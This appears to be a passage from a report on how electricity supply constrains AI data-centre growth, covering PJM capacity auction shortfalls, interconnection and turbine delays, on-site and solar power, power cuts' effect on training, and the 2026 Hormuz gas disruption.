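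In its December 2025 capacity auction, the US grid operator PJM failed for the first time to buy enough generating capacity for its whole region. PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5.1 GW of the 5.25 GW increase in forecast peak demand since the previous auction to data centres. The next auction, in July 2026, had a similar result.

| | Auction for 2027/28 | Auction for 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity PJM wanted | 152.4 GW | 156.0 GW |
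| Bought in the auction | 134.5 GW | 138.3 GW |
| Supplied outside the auction | 11.3 GW | 10.9 GW |
| Shortfall | 6.6 GW | 6.8 GW |
| New plants and upgrades bought | 0.8 GW | 0.5 GW |
| Reserve margin (target 20%) | 14.8% | 14.7% |

PJM later restated the earlier shortfall as 6.5 GW. All these figures except the reserve margin are in accredited capacity.

The July auction bought 3.7 GW more than the one before, but hardly any of this came from new plants. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) explains that PJM counted a larger share of existing plants' rated output and that owners held back less of it. PJM's requirement also rose by 3.6 GW, but demand growth accounts for only about 1.3 GW of that. The rest came from a change in how PJM converts peak demand into accredited capacity.

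A higher price would not have closed the gap. Both auctions reached the price cap, which in July was $325 per megawatt per day. PJM simulated the July auction with the same offers but no cap. The price would have risen to about $555 in most of the region and the total bill by $13.3 billion, but PJM would have obtained only 77 MW more. Owners might have made different offers if there had been no cap. But the auction was held only 23 months before the capacity was due, instead of the usual three years or more, leaving little time to build anything.

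The cap does little to discourage AI companies, either. At $325, the capacity for a 1 GW data centre costs roughly $110 million a year, just over 1% of the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates such a site costs to own and run. The expense matters more to other customers. Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost to data centres, and nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions. Many of those data centres don't exist yet. Crosier and colleagues report that the monitor attributed 40% of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centres that PJM expected to start up in 2027 and 2028.

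### Why the shortfall could almost disappear

The shortfall is a small difference between two large numbers. The forecast peak behind the July auction was about 166 GW, so a 1% error in the forecast changes the shortfall by about 1.6 GW, or nearly a quarter. If the peak turned out 4.4% lower than forecast, there would be no shortfall.

PJM plans to cover the shortfall with a special purchase, called the backstop procurement, in which it would sign contracts of up to 15 years with new suppliers. It originally planned the purchase for September 2026. The federal energy regulator largely accepted the plan but suspended it for five months, and PJM now aims to start on 1 March 2027. PJM (2026) says it will recalculate the shortfall first.

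Utilities have lowered their forecasts of demand from data centres and other large users. As a result, PJM's backstop purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Under the revised plan, utilities must report how much firm growth in large loads they expect, and the areas with the most growth pay the largest share of the cost. That gives utilities a reason to leave out doubtful projects. But the new rules may not explain the whole reduction, because some utilities may have learned that projects were running late.

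The next regular auction, for 2029/30, is due in December 2026. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that the market monitor and state consumer advocates want PJM to delay the auction until it has taken data centres out of the forecast. They argue that the auction could otherwise cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten reliability.

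PJM's requirement is open to dispute even if its demand forecast is right. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) spent six months reconstructing the model that PJM uses to set its reserve. In *Full of Cold Air*, they estimate that errors in the model cost consumers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells its own model of the American grid, so it has a commercial interest in the criticism.

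Longer-range forecasts deserve even less trust. In February 2026, PJM executives warned of a possible shortfall of up to 60 GW over the next decade, according to Bloomberg's *PJM Sees Major Power Shortfall Over Next Decade Amid Data Center Boom* (2026). That is about nine times the gap in either auction, and it assumes no unprecedented effort to build power plants. A warning on that scale is partly meant to prompt such an effort.

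### How large a shock the records imply

The July shortfall corresponds to about 7.3 GW of peak demand. Suppose the forecast was right and PJM kept that much data-centre capacity off its grid in mid-2028. If AI's power capacity were still growing 1.9-fold a year, AI would have about 150 GW worldwide by then, and the loss would be about 5% of that, or roughly a month's growth. If growth had slowed enough that AI reached 100 GW only at the end of 2030, it would have about 55 GW in mid-2028, and the loss would be about 13%.

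These estimates are high for PJM's region because the shortfall is in its reserve. PJM would still have 14.7% more capacity than it needs to meet the forecast peak, and PJM (2026) says the gap would mean "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk", not necessarily any loss of supply. Any supply shortage would probably last a few hours at a time, and data centres could run normally for the rest of the year. But similar shortages in Texas and other regions could add to the loss.

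PJM has only recently begun to publish checks on its data-centre forecasts. Boyd (2026), in *Data Center Accuracy Report*, told PJM's forecasting committee that PJM would compare past forecasts with actual data-centre demand every May. Until several years of results exist, outsiders can't tell whether PJM's stricter screening has gone too far or not far enough. American utilities took years to correct their forecasts when growth in electricity demand slowed after 1973.

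Capacity auctions also give little warning of a fuel shock. They measure whether enough plants will be ready when the grid is under most strain, not whether fuel will keep arriving for months. A developer that installs gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection reduces the peak demand that PJM has to forecast, but the data centre still needs gas.

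## How much does waiting for power slow the building of data centres?

In the United States, a large data centre that depends on the grid takes about 30 months to start running its first chips, while one that generates its own power takes about 18. Phillips-Robins and colleagues drew these estimates from 20 American projects and from what industry sources say about newer ones. An extra year of waiting costs an AI company far more than expensive electricity does, so many developers now build their own power plants. It is less clear that waiting for power slows the industry as a whole, because memory for AI chips is also scarce.

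### From request to first power

A developer first asks the local utility or grid operator to connect a site, stating how much power it will draw and from when. The request joins the interconnection queue, which contains many projects that nobody will build. By October 2025, developers had requested 143.5 GW for data centres in Texas, where total electricity demand had never exceeded 85.9 GW, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026).

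The grid operator then simulates the grid at peak demand with the new site added, and looks for lines and transformers that would overload. It estimates the cost of the upgrades, and the developer decides whether to go on. If the developer does, engineers design the physical connection and quote a price for it, and then the two sides sign an interconnection agreement. For power plants, which have a separate but similar queue, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023. Researchers use the power-plant figures as a stand-in for data centres because they have no better data.

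Studies take so long partly because operators have to repeat them. When one developer withdraws, the upgrades it would have paid for may disappear from the plan, which changes the results for the projects behind it in the queue. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. In one extreme case, a repeated study raised a wind farm's bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. Grid operators now study projects in groups, so a single withdrawal is less disruptive.

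Once the agreement is signed, the utility builds the upgrades. Power plants take about another 35 months to go from approval to operation, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, though that includes building the plant. New transmission lines are a particular problem. The United States built about 700 miles of them a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 a year between 2012 and 2016.

The utility also has to buy equipment, especially large transformers, which manufacturers make to order. Finally it energises the site, usually in stages as the developer fills the buildings. Dates can slip even at this point. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that promise, say, 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers or high-voltage breakers won't arrive in time. The utility often pays no penalty, even when the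 developer has committed more than a billion dollars.

In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait for power can reach seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The 30-month average from Phillips-Robins and colleagues is shorter partly because they usually count from the public announcement, by which time most developers have their permits. Developers also choose places where they can get power, so the average covers projects that found it, while the queue figures include many that didn't.

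The wait also varies a lot between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the time to first operation, averaged across grid-connected and self-powered sites, is 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Their estimate for the United Arab Emirates is the shortest, at 22 months, but it doesn't account for the war in Iran.

A long wait for power slows growth only if developers don't see it coming. If every connection took four years and companies had applied four years ago, their data centres would open on time. Data centres open late when the wait lengthens after companies have made their plans, or when companies want much more power than they foresaw, and AI companies have faced both problems. If every new site in the world opened a year late, computing capacity would be about 62% lower, by the same calculation that gave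 38% for a six-month delay.

### Waiting for equipment

Gas turbines are now a bottleneck both for the grid and for developers who want to bypass the grid. Estimates of the wait differ widely. The table adds figures from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) and from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of a 2026 IEA report.

| Equipment | Wait | Source |
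|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Over 2 years on average, up to 5 | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Transformers that connect power plants | 3–4 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Gas turbines of 50 MW or more | 2–3 years or longer | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Gas turbines | 3–4 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Gas turbines | 4–7 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
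| Gas turbines | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |

Before the shortage, a buyer waited about 18 months for a turbine and about a year for a large transformer. GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has now sold all the turbines it can make through 2028. Estimates of turbine waits differ partly because small turbines arrive sooner than large ones.

### What a month's delay costs

A month's wait for power could cost a data centre's owner as much as a year and a half of electricity. Suppose that 100,000 chips, which would rent for $2 an hour each, sit idle for a month, or about 730 hours. The owner loses $146 million in rent. A site of this size needs up to 131 MW, according to Newkirk and colleagues, and at 8 cents per kWh that much power would cost about $8 million a month.

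The true loss is usually smaller. If the chips can go to another site that has power, they can earn revenue there. If the owner hasn't bought them yet, it can postpone the purchase, and most of the revenue is only delayed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay takes about $550 million off the lifetime value of a 100 MW site. Such a site would earn about $2.4 billion in its first full year, so less than a quarter of the forgone revenue is lost for good. At that rate, the month's delay in the example would cost about $33 million, which is still more than four times the electricity bill.

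Moving the chips works only if another site has spare power, so it would help less in a general shortage. A frontier company may also lose more than the rent, because it would have used the computing to improve its next model.

### Is solar power the fastest way out?

Newkirk and colleagues compare four ways of powering a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, and include delay as a monetary cost. The options are a grid connection, off-grid gas turbines with diesel backup, and two off-grid systems of solar panels and batteries. One solar system converts the electricity to alternating current (AC), which the grid uses. The other keeps it as direct current (DC), which panels produce and chips use, and this avoids some energy losses and expensive equipment. Each off-grid system must meet the site's full demand in at least 99% of the hours in a year.

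Their measure is the speed-adjusted cost of energy:

speed-adjusted cost per kWh = (cost of the power system + rental value of the chips during the wait) ÷ electricity delivered

This estimate is based on a chip value of $2.40 an hour and a discount rate of 7% a year for future costs and electricity. At that value, the site's chips are worth $2.1 billion a year. Each extra year of waiting adds roughly 20 cents per kWh when its cost is spread over the electricity the site would use in its lifetime.

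Without this adjustment, the grid is nearly always cheapest. Grid power costs 5.5 cents per kWh in Houston, whereas off-grid solar in West Texas costs 27 cents with DC and 33 cents with AC. Off-grid solar is expensive because the panels and batteries must keep the site running through the longest cloudy spell of the year. Two places in Colorado and northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, yet solar costs 21 cents in one and 61 cents in the other, where the worst five days are much darker.

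Pricing the delay reverses the ranking in most of the country:

| Power system | Time to first power | Share of locations where it is cheapest | Share if gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, DC | 2 years | 85% | 55% |
| Solar and batteries, AC | 2 years | 0% | 0% |
| Gas turbines | 4 years | Almost none | 35% |
| Grid | 2.5–5 years, depending on the state | 15% | 9% |

Grid power is still the better option in places such as East Texas and Georgia, where industrial power costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes about three years.

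This result depends heavily on treating all the forgone rent as a loss. At the median location, solar beats the grid only if an hour of a chip's time is worth more than $1.61. If the owner loses less than a quarter of the rent, as in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, the relevant value is about 55 cents, and the grid is cheaper in more than half of locations. The grid waits are also doubtful, because they come from the queues for power plants. If a grid-connected site takes 30 months, solar has a head start of only six months, worth about 10 cents per kWh, which doesn't make up for its higher cost in Texas.

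The comparison also leaves out the small turbines and reciprocating engines (which work like a car's) that developers are buying. Newkirk and colleagues assume that an off-grid gas plant takes four years, whereas Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow 18 months for sites that use this smaller equipment. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Nobody has yet shown that an all-DC system works at this scale, and some of the equipment that protects it from electrical faults isn't commercially available.

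So the 85% figure is a poor forecast of what developers will build. The more general finding, that speed matters more than the price of power, is much more reliable. It holds even if a month's delay costs $33 million rather than $146 million.

### Running out of room on the grid

Grid headroom is the accredited capacity left after an operator covers peak demand and its required reserve. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who track 40,000 American generators, expect US headroom to turn negative by 2027. As with PJM's shortfall, that would mean thinner reserves but not necessarily a loss of supply.

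They forecast that the United States will add about 15 GW a year of accredited capacity, the output grid operators count on when supply is tightest, rising to more than 20 GW a year by the end of the decade. Data centres would add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030. Solar farms and batteries will each add over 20 GW a year of rated output, but grid operators accredit little of it. They would accredit a larger share of the output of new gas plants, but fewer than 10 GW of these will open in each of 2026 and 2027 because a plant now takes at least four years to develop, up from about two.

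A power plant that clears the grid-connection queue may still never open. On PJM's grid, projects totalling about 57 GW have finished their studies and received or signed connection agreements. But since 2020, developers have abandoned 24 GW of projects after signing, mostly because they couldn't get permits, equipment or finance. PJM now has a faster track that studies some new plants in about ten months, but this helps only if developers can then build them.

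Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues conclude that from 2028 well over half of new American data centres will rely on power generated on site, and that by 2029 developers will be buying more than 50 GW of generating equipment a year. The IEA expects far less, with 15–27 GW of on-site gas serving data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It also doubts that on-site power is faster once many developers want it, because they all need turbines or engines. A site needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, so that it can keep running through breakdowns and swings in demand.

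Construction so far fits the IEA's forecast better than SemiAnalysis's. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, puts the American pipeline of on-site gas projects at 47 GW. *The IEA Weighs in* puts proposed on-site capacity at 70 GW, of which only 5.6 GW is under construction. The two forecasts differ partly because SemiAnalysis expects much more demand than the IEA does.

Still, the IEA may be too cautious. Newer suppliers of engines and fuel cells have expanded faster than many expected, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. AI companies also demand less reliability than they used to. Meta aims for many of its AI data centres to be available 99% of the time, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year, compared with about five minutes under the old standard of 99.999%. Sites that can tolerate more downtime need fewer spare generators. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew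 of no AI data centre with plans for more than 1 GW of off-grid power. By June 2026, several leading developers were planning sites of 5 GW or more in Texas.

Texas also lets data centres with their own new generators connect before the grid can meet their full demand. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a 1,000 MW data centre can connect early if it never draws more than an agreed amount from the grid, such as 100 MW. Most developers treat on-site power as temporary, until they get a full grid connection, but Meta has designed its Ohio campus never to join PJM's grid.

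On-site gas generation exposes a data centre directly to the fuel market. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that, for a small turbine plant, each extra dollar per million British thermal units of gas adds about 1.2 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. An AI company could afford a $10 rise in the gas price, but it couldn't run the site without gas. Nuclear power would avoid this risk, though probably not this decade. Data-centre companies had agreements for 45 GW from small modular reactors by the end of 2025, but in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) expect the first to open only around 2030.

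### Spreading one training run over many sites

A company that can't get 10 GW in one place might get it from 23 smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through such a case, with data centres next to existing gas plants that each have 300–800 MW to spare. A 4,800 km ring of optical fibre connects the data centres.

In data parallelism, each site keeps a full copy of the model and uses part of each batch of training data to calculate how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change. The sites then combine their results and update their copies before starting the next batch. This is practical only if the sites spend little time waiting for one another.

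Epoch AI gives the example of a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained for 100 days across data centres linked in a ring, using about 100 times as much computation as Grok 4. The run needs about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. For each update, a signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. Sending the changes takes about another 200 milliseconds if each link carries 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even if sites could not compute while communicating, the run would take only about five days longer. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

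Nobody has trained a model on anything like this scale across distant sites. In the closest test that Epoch AI cites, Nvidia trained a much smaller model, with 340 billion parameters, in two data centres 1,000 km apart. More sites also mean more equipment that can fail and more local authorities to satisfy. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, and to split training mainly when it needs more than 10 GW.

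Splitting a training run across sites makes power easier to find and frees a company from depending on any one utility, but it doesn't add to the power supply. Each of the 23 sites would still need transformers and either a grid connection or its own generators. The gas plants in Epoch AI's example have spare capacity because they run mainly when demand peaks, and the largest produces only 2% of what it could in a year. At peak times, the data centres would have to use less power or get it elsewhere.

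### Is power really the limit?

How much computing AI companies can do depends on whichever is scarcer, chips or the power to run them. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford University's Hazy Research group, concludes that the United States is short of power, while export controls have left China short of chips. If that is right, longer waits for power in the United States would slow American companies but not their Chinese rivals.

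CSIS goes further and calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Its strongest claim is that the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity for the chips they already own. A count of idle chips would settle this. The closest figure is Epoch AI's estimate that 20–40% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running, but ordinary installation times could explain that. Few chips may be idle even if power is scarce, because companies usually take delivery of them near the end of construction.

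Works in Progress agrees that power is the bottleneck but blames the connection process, not a lack of electricity. It reports that 42% of generating capacity in Texas went unused for half of 2024, whereas CSIS says the United States has effectively no spare capacity. Both can be right, because CSIS counts the capacity left over at peak demand and Works in Progress counts what is unused at other times. Data centres could use much of that spare capacity if they cut their demand at peak times.

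Works in Progress also quotes the heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, who all say energy limits them. They know their own businesses, but they want governments to speed up permits and grid connections, so their statements are weaker evidence than they seem.

In December 2025, Epoch AI argued in the newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think". Epoch AI had earlier expected, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, that power would be the first limit on AI growth, ahead of chip manufacturing. Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, thinks American supply will "probably" keep up, because companies that can afford the chips can also afford to pay extra for power. American electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. Ostrovsky takes this as a sign that supply stopped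 growing because demand did, and that supply can grow again.

Money can't always buy power quickly, though. When PJM simulated its July 2026 auction without a price cap, the higher price brought in almost no extra capacity. AI companies have done better by paying for things that grid operators don't buy, such as small engines and rented turbines. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and the capacity of large AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, according to the IEA's satellite tracking. Waiting for power has clearly not stopped the industry from growing, though it might have slowed that growth.

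The second International AI Safety Report treats a lack of energy as only one possible cause of a slowdown, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

Chip shortages also slow the building of data centres. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Kauf also lists advanced packaging, which combines processors and memory in a single unit, among the bottlenecks for data centres. Supplies of advanced chips, turbines and transformers all tightened over the past year, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

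Litowitz and colleagues estimate that American AI in 2024 produced far less text than its electricity would have allowed, so chips were the limit. They expect power to become the limit by 2028, according to AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026). Their calculation covers the total supply of electricity, so it can't show whether a particular site will be connected on time. But lead times suggest a similar date. High-end memory takes one to two years to arrive and most gas turbines take three to five, so chip supply will probably recover first.

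Until then, the memory shortage reduces the effect of any delay in power. If a data centre's chips are going to arrive six months late, a four-month delay in its power doesn't set it back any further, and an eight-month delay adds only two months. The same power delay would set it back more in 2028 or 2029, if chips are plentiful again and the grid has no spare capacity left.

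## What happens to data centres when the grid runs short?

A data centre that loses grid power for a few hours can often keep working on its own generators. If it has to stop, it loses little more than the computing it would have done in those hours. A hundred hours without power would reduce its computing for the year by about 1.1%. Shortages would have to add up to weeks before they slowed AI as much as late grid connections do.

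### Who loses power first

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the emergency steps that American grid operators follow. An operator that expects to run short first brings every available power plant online, then calls on customers who have agreed, usually for payment, to use less in an emergency. If that isn't enough, it declares a level 3 alert, and utilities start cutting off customers who pay for uninterrupted supply. They usually rotate these blackouts among neighbourhoods.

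In 2026, the US government added a last step before blackouts, in which data centres run their backup generators. This step relies on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Secretary of Energy order almost any temporary change to the electricity system in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) lists 39 events since 2000 that led to orders under section 202(c), 14 of them in the first nine months of 2026.

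The Department of Energy issued one of these orders, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources*, on 3 July, during a heatwave. It extended PJM's power to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites as a last resort, but exempted hospitals, emergency call centres, gas pipelines and similar facilities. PJM had expected demand to peak at about 163 GW on 2 July, and it nearly called on the generators that evening.

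A data centre that obeys such an order stops drawing power from the grid but can keep computing. The main limit is fuel, since a site typically stores only enough diesel for a day or two and a winter storm can delay deliveries. It is unclear how much operators have used these powers. The American Public Power Association reports that backup generators ran during a cold spell in Florida in February 2026, but the Congressional Research Service could not establish how much operators had used them in emergencies generally.

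Shortages can also occur outside the summer and winter peaks. Power plant owners traditionally do maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is low. In May 2026, a heatwave arrived while plants were down for this maintenance, and PJM needed an emergency order, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026). Data centres use nearly the same amount of power all year, which leaves less spare capacity for maintenance.

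Under Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, utilities must be able to cut off large users when the grid needs forced blackouts. This applies to users of 75 MW or more that connect after 2025. The law also lets the grid operator, ERCOT, tell large sites with backup generators to run them or use less power, but only after ERCOT has exhausted its other options.

PJM tried to go further and failed. In August 2026 it asked to connect large users that hadn't brought enough new generating capacity, on condition that they accepted power cuts in a shortage. E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* describes a register of new customers with peak demand of at least 50 MW, who would have faced cuts, with compensation, from June 2027. These customers would have lost power before those who are paid in advance to reduce their use. The American Public Power Association explains that PJM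 would have divided the cuts among areas based on how much new demand in each lacked new generation.

On 9 October, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads to the grid. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A data centre built beside a power plant can still choose cheaper grid service that it may lose when capacity is short. For most other data centres in PJM's region, the states will largely decide which lose service first.

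### When data centres leave without warning

On 22 July 2026, a routine transmission disturbance led data centres in northern Virginia to switch nearly 3.9 GW of demand to their own generators without warning. That was equal to almost two fifths of the roughly 10 GW of large computing sites served by the grid operator, PJM. Voltage and frequency jumped because power plants were suddenly producing more than customers were using. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) calls it the largest such transfer in PJM's history.

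PJM wants large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances. Its proposed rules would take effect in January 2027 and give existing sites a year to comply. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC filed its own proposal in November.

The July event suggests that backup power can replace grid power at gigawatt scale. It is weaker evidence for AI training, because many data centres in northern Virginia run ordinary cloud services and have full backup. An AI data centre with fewer backup generators may have to stop when it loses grid power.

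### What a power cut does to a training run

A training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything needed to resume training. If the power fails, the chips lose whatever they have done since the last save. An unplanned stop is equally likely to come at any point between two saves, so:

average time lost per unplanned stop = half the time between saves + time to restart

If a company saves its training run every hour, an unplanned stop loses half an hour of work on average. With 20 such stops in a year and an hour to restart after each, the company would lose 30 hours, or 0.3% of the year, plus the time without power. When a grid operator gives notice, the company can save just before shutting down and lose almost no work.

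AI companies have had to get good at restarting because large clusters break down so often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. Saving more often reduces the lost work but takes time itself, and a standard approximation gives the best compromise:

best time between saves ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

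If each save pauses training for a minute and a failure occurs every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes. One extra power cut a month would hardly change that.

Power cuts can still be worse than ordinary faults because they stop the whole cluster at once, and the cooling has to be running before the chips can restart. If a training run spans several sites that update the model together, an outage at one can hold up all the others until engineers reconfigure the run. But 100 hours of outages during a run would delay the finished model by only about four days, plus the time spent restarting.

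### What happens to users

A company can't hold chatbot requests for four days, but it can send them to another site that already has the model loaded, usually with a delay too short for users to notice. Whether this works depends on how busy the other sites are.

Suppose a company serves its users from ten equal sites and one loses power. If all ten were running at 80% of capacity, the other nine can take over and run at 89%. If they were at 95%, the nine can't handle all the requests, so the company has to turn away about 5% of them or make users wait. It could first switch to smaller models or limit free accounts.

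A frontier company can also shift chips from research to serving customers. OpenAI uses roughly half its compute for research and development, so it could in principle keep serving its paying customers through a large regional outage by pausing experiments. Users might notice nothing while research fell behind, so a chatbot staying online is poor evidence that a shortage has had no effect on AI progress.

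### Trading interruptions for a faster connection

Short interruptions would cost a data centre much less than a late opening, so it could agree to them in return for an earlier grid connection. At the first-year revenue that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, 100 hours of complete shutdown would cost a new 100 MW site about $27 million, and opening a year late would cost about 20 times as much.

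The best-known estimate, from Duke University's *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), is that American grids could take about 76 GW of new demand if the new users accepted cuts amounting to 0.25% of their maximum annual consumption. That is probably more than all the world's AI chips need at the end of 2026.

The study took several years of hourly demand on 22 grids, which cover about 95% of the country's peak demand, and added a constant new load to every hour. It counted any excess over the highest seasonal demand each grid had already met as a cut. The 0.25% is a share of the new load's annual energy, equal to about 22 hours at full power. The cuts would be spread over about 85 hours a year, so the new users would lose about a quarter of their power in an average affected hour. A typical cut would last under two hours.

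The 76 GW is best read as an upper limit. The calculation leaves out bottlenecks in the transmission network and assumes that a grid that has met its seasonal peak once can do so whenever it needs to. That assumption can fail when plants are down for maintenance, as in PJM's emergency in May 2026. The cuts are also averages, and in a bad year a long heatwave could require much deeper ones. Much of the spare capacity may also go to ordinary data centres and factories that won't cut their use when power is short.

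*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) describes a field trial in Phoenix, Arizona, that tested whether AI computing can cut its power use on request. Software from the startup Emerald AI lowered the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours when local electricity demand was high. It slowed or paused jobs according to how much delay their users would tolerate, and the jobs stayed within those limits.

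The trial shows that the method works, but it used only 256 GPUs, while a frontier cluster has 100,000 or more. Emerald AI also had a commercial interest in the result. CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, whose author advises Emerald AI, says grid planners still lack proof of how large data centres will behave and won't count on flexibility they can't verify. It mentions a test at a 70 MW data centre, but that test used computing equipment other than GPUs.

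A University of Edinburgh study, *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), models the transmission network, which is one of the main gaps in the Duke estimate. It places three data centres on a standard test grid and simulates every hour of a year. The data centres can postpone batch jobs, which have no user waiting, and send some user requests to a different site.

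| What the data centres can do | Capacity the grid can host | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing flexible | 4.64 GW | – |
| Move requests between sites | 4.88 GW | 5% |
| Postpone batch jobs | 5.62 GW | 21% |
| Both | 6.23 GW | 34% |

Postponing work helped about four times as much as moving it. That should suit AI companies, since training and experiments can wait. But these gains come from a modified test network with three data centres, so the percentages may not carry over to PJM or Texas. In the model, the data centres also have to finish all their work, so they need spare chips to catch up. A company that already runs its chips around the clock can't catch up and loses the postponed computing.

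### When outages start to matter

The table converts hours of complete shutdown into lost computing. The last column gives how long the industry's compute would take to grow enough to make up for the loss if it kept growing at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year.

| Case | Hours at zero power | Share of a year's compute | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in the Duke estimate | 22 | 0.25% | 1 day |
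| Texas blackouts of 2021, if a site stayed off throughout | about 70 | 0.8% | 3 days |
| A very bad year | 100 | 1.1% | 4 days |
| Energy Department's model for 2030, more supply | 270 | 3.1% | 12 days |
| Energy Department's model for 2030, less supply | 817 | 9.3% | 5 weeks |
| Same loss as opening all new sites 3 months late | 1,840 | 21% | 3 months |

In February 2021, extreme cold froze equipment at power plants and gas wells in Texas, and the grid operator, ERCOT, had to cut as much as 20 GW of demand. The blackouts lasted less than three days, but the failure of the gas supply is the most worrying part for AI companies that generate their own power. A site that burns gas from the same pipelines may lose its supply at the same time as the grid can't provide backup power.

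The Energy Department's figures look far more alarming. In 2025, it modelled the American grid in 2030 with 101 GW of extra demand, half of it from data centres, and found that supply would fall short in 270 to 817 hours of the year, up from about 8 now. The table assumes that data centres would be completely off in all those hours, which exaggerates their loss. The department doesn't expect grid operators to allow so many shortages. According to the Congressional Research Service, it says the hours represent "unrealizable AI and data center load growth", meaning that operators would refuse or delay new connections first.

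Outages have little effect on a year's AI progress until they total several hundred hours, and they would have to total about 11 weeks to slow it as much as grid connection delays do. Shorter outages could set back a single company if its largest cluster were in the affected region. Heatwaves and storms don't last 11 weeks, but a loss of imported fuel could. That risk is greater for chip-making countries such as Taiwan and South Korea than for the United States.

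## What did the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 do to AI?

The closure more than doubled the price of natural gas in Europe and Asia, but there is no clear sign that it slowed the growth of AI computing. It hardly affected American data centres, because gas stayed cheap in the United States. Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea were more exposed, but electricity is such a small part of their costs that they could outbid most other users. Planned data centres in Europe and Asia, and projects in the Gulf, were at greater risk.

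### What the war cut off

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, almost stopped. The closure cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), most of it from one site, Ras Laffan in Qatar. The US Energy Information Administration's *International LNG prices rise amid Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026) reports that the ship-tracking firm Kpler knew of no loaded LNG tanker crossing the strait between 1 March and 24 April. On 4 March QatarEnergy, the state gas company, declared force majeure, which excuses a supplier from its contracts when events beyond its control prevent delivery.

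Iranian strikes in March damaged two of Qatar's 14 trains, the production lines that chill gas into liquid. QatarEnergy's chief executive said repairs would keep 12.8 million tons a year, or 17% of the country's export capacity, offline for three to five years, according to Reuters' *Iran Attack Wipes Out 17% of Qatar's LNG Capacity* (2026). On that estimate, Qatar could not restore those lines before 2029 even with the strait fully open.

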